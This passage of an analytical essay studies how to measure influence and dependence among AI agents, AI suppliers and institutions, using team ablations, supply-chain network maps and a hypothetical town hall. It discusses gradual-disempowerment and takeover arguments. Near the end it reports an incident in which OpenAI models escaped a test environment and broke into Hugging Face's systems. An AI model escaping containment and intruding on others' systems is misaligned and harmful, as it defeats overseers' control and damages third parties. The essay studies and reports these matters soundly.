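A researcher trying to locate influence would therefore have to add owners to the map, with ties showing who writes each agent's instructions. Owners may also carry influence between agents. If an owner reads an exchange on the forum and rewrites their agent's instructions in response, one agent has influenced another through a person, and the comment log does not show it. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) takes a step towards this by asking owners whether they have changed how they instruct their agents. It also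 asks the agents what they decide on their own, but their answers could come from the same instructions.

### Removing an agent from a team

Researchers can test influence more directly when agents work together on a task. They can remove one agent, run the same task again and measure how much worse the team does. That difference is the agent's contribution, whatever its position on the network map.

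In a hypothetical team of five AI agents that writes software, a coordinator exchanges messages with a planner, a coder and two checkers. The other four don't message each other. The whole team solves 80 of 100 tasks. When the researcher removes the coordinator, the other four can message each other directly.

| Agent removed | Betweenness in the full team | Tasks solved without it |
|---|---|---|
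| Coordinator | 6 | 78 |
| Planner | 0 | 70 |
| Coder | 0 | 10 |
| One checker | 0 | 79 |

The coordinator has the highest possible score on every measure of centrality but contributes only two tasks, while the coder, on the edge of the network, contributes 70. If the other agents could not write to each other, removing the coordinator would isolate all four and the team would probably solve nothing. The result therefore depends on whether the remaining agents can form new ties, as it did for the small charities that could write to a second foundation.

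Removing one agent at a time also underestimates agents that can replace each other. Suppose the team solves only 50 tasks without either checker. Whichever checker joins first adds 29 tasks, and the other adds one. Averaging over both orders credits each checker with 15 tasks. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, uses this kind of average. The example also fits Emerson's account of dependence, since the team depends little on either checker only because it has the other.

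Experiments with real teams suggest that ties can help identify dispensable agents if researchers weight the ties by results. In *AgentDropout* (2025), Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights of the ties between agents based on how well the team did on its tasks, then removed the agents with the weakest ties. The smaller teams exchanged less text and did slightly better on average. Ranking agents by the strength of their ties is a form of degree, but counting messages could give a very different ranking, because an agent that sends many messages may add nothing to the answer.

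Researchers can also alter an agent instead of removing it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), Huang and colleagues introduced errors into agents' work and compared teams arranged in a line, as equals, or with one agent above two others that talked to each other. Performance fell least in the teams with an agent in charge, so the arrangement of ties affected how much one agent's errors damaged the result.

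Altering an agent can reveal influence that removing it would miss. A team does just as well without a checker that approves everything. But if the other agents trust its approval, someone could ruin every task by altering it to demand a harmful change to the code.

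## Dependence of people and organizations on AI systems

A researcher can remove one agent from a team and run the task again, but nobody can safely do that with the AI systems that banks, hospitals and town halls already use. Researchers have therefore mapped who builds, supplies and uses these systems. Some people want such maps because they fear that ordinary people will lose influence over institutions as those institutions come to rely on AI.

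### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that economies and governments serve most people tolerably well partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because institutions need their work. The last reason weakens if AI systems do the work instead. A profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, says this could happen even if the systems never scheme against anyone. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that doesn't, and rich companies can influence governments.

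In Emerson's terms, people have power over an institution that depends on them. Suppose a town's clerks go on strike. The mayor has to settle within days if the clerks do all the paperwork, but can wait if AI assistants do nine tenths of it. The clerks still have the same jobs and talk to the same people, so a map of contacts would not show that they have lost power.

The main objection, made in the essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that the convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want, or leave power with a few people instead of nobody. Wages may disappear, but people will still own companies and collect the profits, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. If the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies have honest AI advisers, they will see their own loss of control coming and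 have strong reason to prevent it. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement.

Defenders of the argument reply that a formal title doesn't guarantee control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. Someone using the positional method carelessly would put him at the top of the British state. But the example also supports the other side. English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution, and one was executed, so the loss was not too gradual for anyone to resist.

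Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and his co-authors for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they leave out resistance by people who see their influence slipping and may organize, strike or vote for restrictions.

Repeated maps could help with these disagreements. If power is concentrating, institutions will depend more on a few owners of AI companies and less on everyone else. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, institutions will eventually stop depending even on the owners. If people resist successfully, some institutions should start to depend on them again. Researchers would have to record how much institutions depend on people, but the largest existing maps record who supplies AI to whom.

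### Who supplies whom

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) treat models and datasets as nodes and draw an arrow from each to whatever people make with it. In one example, software that reads scanned pages feeds a text-extraction tool, which a hiring tool uses to help predict the quality of job candidates. The firm that makes the hiring tool probably knows its direct supplier but may not know who supplies that supplier.

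Hopkins and colleagues also define "dispersed control", which a product has if somebody could change an upstream component in a way that the product's owner can't undo by changing only the owner's own part. This resembles Dahl's definition of power, but it takes the suppliers as fixed, so it treats an owner who could find another supplier by tomorrow the same as one who could not. They offer a formal model and did not measure how common such control is.

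*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest map of actual companies. The researchers began with 36 developers of large models and searched the web for each one's deals, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organizations from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the map has 4,520 organizations and 37,472 ties, including investments, partnerships, sales and regulation. A relationship counts as a new tie for every month in which a document mentions it. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand and found 45 correct and one partly wrong, but they could not check the sources for the other four.

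| Organization | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Organizations up to two steps downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.044 | 1,773 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.034 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 1,598 |

Google has the highest degree and betweenness, OpenAI has the highest PageRank, and the chip designer NVIDIA has the most organizations downstream. But all fifteen organizations with the highest degree were among the 36 the search began with, so the ranking partly reflects the choice of boundary, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge.

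They also used SpringRank, a measure that ranks suppliers above the organizations they supply. The chip manufacturer TSMC, which was not one of the original 36, came first, and the United States came last because it mostly appears as a buyer. This ranking is a poor guide to influence. The map includes a plan by the Chinese company ByteDance to spend about $14 billion on NVIDIA chips in 2026, on condition that NVIDIA had permission to sell them in China. Although the United States ranks last, it could stop this sale because it restricts such exports.

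To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of everyone's shares:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

The reciprocal, $1/H$, is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same $H$. It is about 28 for ties that involve AI models, out of 1,204 companies on that part of the map, and about 18 for chips and computing, out of 740. $H$ is calculated here from shares of reported ties, so a small pilot project counts as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect shares of revenue would be more concentrated.

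They conclude that concentration is rising, because the best-connected tenth of companies hold a growing share of the ties. But they report that $1/H$ also rose, which indicates falling concentration. Both can happen when many small companies join a network, because the newcomers make the whole distribution more unequal while slightly reducing each top company's share.

The map also doesn't show which side of a deal needs the other more. Reddit licenses its users' posts to OpenAI, so the arrow runs from Reddit to OpenAI. In September 2026, with the licence due to expire the following year, investors disagreed about whether such deals were good or bad for Reddit. OpenAI may be able to train on other text, and Reddit may be able to license its posts to somebody else, but the dataset has no field for such alternatives.

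### Families of open models

Developers can download an open model, often from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and adapt it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on the site and linked two models wherever the documentation named one as derived from the other. A language model from IBM, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were adapted directly from it, and only two of those were adapted further.

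A large family of derived models shows that many people found the original useful, but not that its developer can tell them what to do. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tended to become more permissive with each generation, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms. The developer also can't cut off people who have downloaded a model, because they can keep running it after the original disappears.

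A developer can still affect what others do with its base model without ever speaking to them. Hopkins and colleagues found that when a base model met certain standards of fairness, developers who adapted it faced a different trade-off between fairness and performance.

Downloads roughly indicate how popular each model is. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads before late 2022. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads of models created in the last year of the data, and American developers for 15.8 per cent. Users with no known affiliation had twice the share of either.

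The largest share of downloads that year, 16.4 per cent, went to lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent. Crediting each download to the original developer largely removes the repackagers' share. Longpre and colleagues count both ways because either can be reasonable, since the repackager decides which version people get and the original developer decides most of what that version can do.

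Download counts can overstate or understate use, however. One popular program automatically downloads a small, old model whenever its developers test their code, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues therefore exclude downloads of models more than a year old from much of their analysis. They can't correct for undercounting, such as when a hospital downloads a model once and uses it on 10,000 patients.

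### Taking the assistant away

AI companies can count use directly. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues used OpenAI's records to estimate that the chatbot had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and that more than 70 per cent of their messages were unrelated to work. But a company can see only its own customers' messages, and it usually can't tell whether a customer also pays for a rival service or what the customer does with the answer. Counting messages also gives a request for a soup recipe the same weight as a doctor's question about a dose.

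Financial regulators ask firms about their use of AI because a fault at a shared supplier could affect many banks at once. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, a third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the model suppliers named. The firms also rated the importance of each use, and gave only 16 per cent the highest rating. Such a survey comes closer to measuring dependence than a count of messages does, but a bank may not know which model its supplier uses.

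Outages and bans provide better evidence, because they show what people do without the tool. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just been in the news. Some investors evidently relied on ChatGPT to interpret news and, at least for a few hours, preferred to wait rather than trade without it.

Italy provided a longer test in the spring of 2023, when its data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first studied about 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks more. With a larger sample of over 36,000,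 they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse at routine tasks. Losing a tool that people use every day may therefore do them little harm, or even help them for a while.

ChatGPT had also been available to those programmers for only four months, and they still knew how to work without it. Somebody who learned to program with an assistant might take much longer to recover, but would also have more rival assistants to choose from than anyone had in 2023. A programmer who evades a ban by reaching ChatGPT through another country still depends on OpenAI.

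### Eight offices and one model

Suppose eight offices in a town hall use AI assistants. Five use assistant P and three use assistant Q, which comes from a different company. Both assistants run on the same model, M. If either assistant becomes unavailable, its offices can switch to the other in a day. If M becomes unavailable, all eight offices need an assistant that runs on another model.

| What becomes unavailable | Share of offices affected | Office-days lost if replacing M takes 1 day | Office-days lost if replacing M takes 60 days |
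|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5/8 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 3/8 | 3 | 3 |
| M | 8/8 | 8 | 480 |

A survey that records only which assistant each office uses would show two suppliers, with shares of 5/8 and 3/8. The index $H$ would be 0.53, equivalent to about 1.9 equal suppliers. Counting by model instead gives one supplier, M's developer, and an $H$ of 1. That developer may therefore matter more to the town than either assistant's company, even if nobody in the town hall has heard of it.

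Even with a share of 8/8, how much the town depends on M varies with how long its offices would take to switch to another model. If every office can switch in a day, the developer of M can't demand much, because the town would lose only eight office-days by refusing. If each office needs 60 days to test a replacement and retrain its staff, the town would lose 480 office-days, and it will probably accept a large price increase before switching.

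An office's estimate of its switching time can also be accurate if that office switches alone but too short if all eight switch at once. If M fails, thousands of its other customers will look for a replacement on the same morning, and the remaining suppliers may not have enough computing capacity for everyone.

### A study of one town

A researcher applying the methods of the Altneustadt and Towertown studies would map people and organizations together with the AI assistants they use, the models behind those assistants, and the companies that build and run them. Most of these companies would be far away, like the out-of-state owner of the paper mill.

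The ties should record who relies on whom for what. An office might use the same assistant to correct spelling and to recommend who gets a housing grant, but only the second use would matter much to residents. The researcher could take the amount of use from the assistants' records, since people misremember their contacts, and then ask staff what they do with the results. The researcher should also ask how long each office could manage without its staff. If that time grows from year to year, the staff are losing the power that a strike used to give them.

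For each task, the researcher would then ask managers what else the office could use and how long the change would take. Managers may guess badly, so it would help to switch the assistant off for a day on tasks where a delay does no harm. The office may find that the change takes longer than expected, for example because nobody remembers the password to the old system.

Pappi measured reputation by asking office-holders whom they had to reckon with. A researcher could next ask the same question, allowing people to name an AI company or an assistant. Officials will probably name companies they have read about. If they name P's company but not M's developer, the map includes a developer that the reputation question missed, although that developer may just be an obscure supplier with little influence.

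The last step is to test the map against decisions. Suppose officials write down their views on 200 planning applications before seeing any recommendation from the assistant, and disagree with it on 40. To make the comparison that Dahl's definition requires, the researcher shows them the recommendation in 20 of these cases, chosen at random, and only asks them to think again in the other 20. If they change their minds in 12 of the first 20 and 3 of the second, the recommendation changed about nine decisions.

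The study would still miss some influence if the assistant also sorts the post, because officials may never decide on applications it puts at the bottom of the pile. Bachrach and Baratz's objection applies to assistants as well as to leaders, but with an assistant, the researcher can check for this by having a person sort a random sample of the same post.

### Whose influence it is

A successful test would show that the recommendation mattered, but not whose wishes it reflected. Town leaders had their own interests, which a researcher could at least ask them about. If assistant P tends to recommend car parks, that could come from the developer that trained M, the company that wrote P's instructions, the official who phrased the question, or an unintended tendency of the model.

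The researcher can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time. If Q gives the same advice on the same applications and an assistant that runs on a different model doesn't, the cause is probably M. If only P recommends car parks, the cause is more likely to be its instructions. If P recommends them to only one official, the cause is more likely to be the way that official asks. But even if the cause is M, that doesn't show that M's developer wants car parks. The developer may never have noticed the tendency, in which case the developer has affected the town without getting anything it wanted.

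Some events are harder still to attribute. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Associated Press, which Cen and colleagues quote, reported that OpenAI's system had done this "on its own". Their map has only organizations as nodes, so the event appears as an incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face. This is sensible for deciding who should answer for the damage, but it shows an action that OpenAI apparently didn't order the same way as one its managers planned. A map with separate nodes for models and their developers could distinguish these cases. A map of Moltbook could do the same by including the agents' owners.

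Copies of one model can also act alike without any contact. Suppose each of the eight offices wrongly rejects 5 per cent of valid claims. If their errors were independent, all eight would wrongly reject the same valid claim about once in 26 billion times. If all eight follow M, they could do so once in 20. Leaders in a town who always agree have usually talked to each other, or at least know the same people, but a researcher who looked for such conversations among the eight offices would find none.

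Blockmodelling handles this better than path distance if the researcher has traced the offices' assistants, P and Q, back to M, because all eight offices then have a tie to M. Otherwise, the five offices that use P and the three that use Q will look like two independent groups that happen to agree.

### Influence without dependence

The best argument for mapping dependence is that the people involved often can't see it. Each office knows which assistant it uses, but to discover M, somebody has to collect answers from all eight offices and ask the assistants' companies about their suppliers. The town can then arrange a replacement before M fails or its price doubles. Such a map is useful even if it doesn't rank anyone correctly by influence.

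The map could be seriously misleading as a measure of influence, however. Every office also depends on the electricity company, which could cause the town serious hardship by cutting off its supply but has no say in who gets a housing grant. An AI supplier may be able both to disrupt an office by withdrawing its service and to influence the office's decisions, but it can also have one of these powers without the other. An office that could replace its assistant in a day may still follow every recommendation it gets. On Emerson's measure, this office hardly depends on its supplier, yet the supplier's product decides its cases. Another office may depend heavily on its supplier because replacing its assistant would take a year, even though the assistant only corrects spelling.

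Growing use of AI doesn't necessarily mean that people are losing influence. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales largely assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and treats whether people would lose theirs as a further question. If an assistant helps residents appeal against unfair parking fines, the town gains many new ties to AI, and the residents gain influence over the council.

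People may also react to the map. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If a newspaper reports that the whole town hall depends on M, some offices may switch to another model, and a survey the next year will find less dependence than the first one predicted. The first survey could still have been right, so the researcher would have to ask the offices why they switched.
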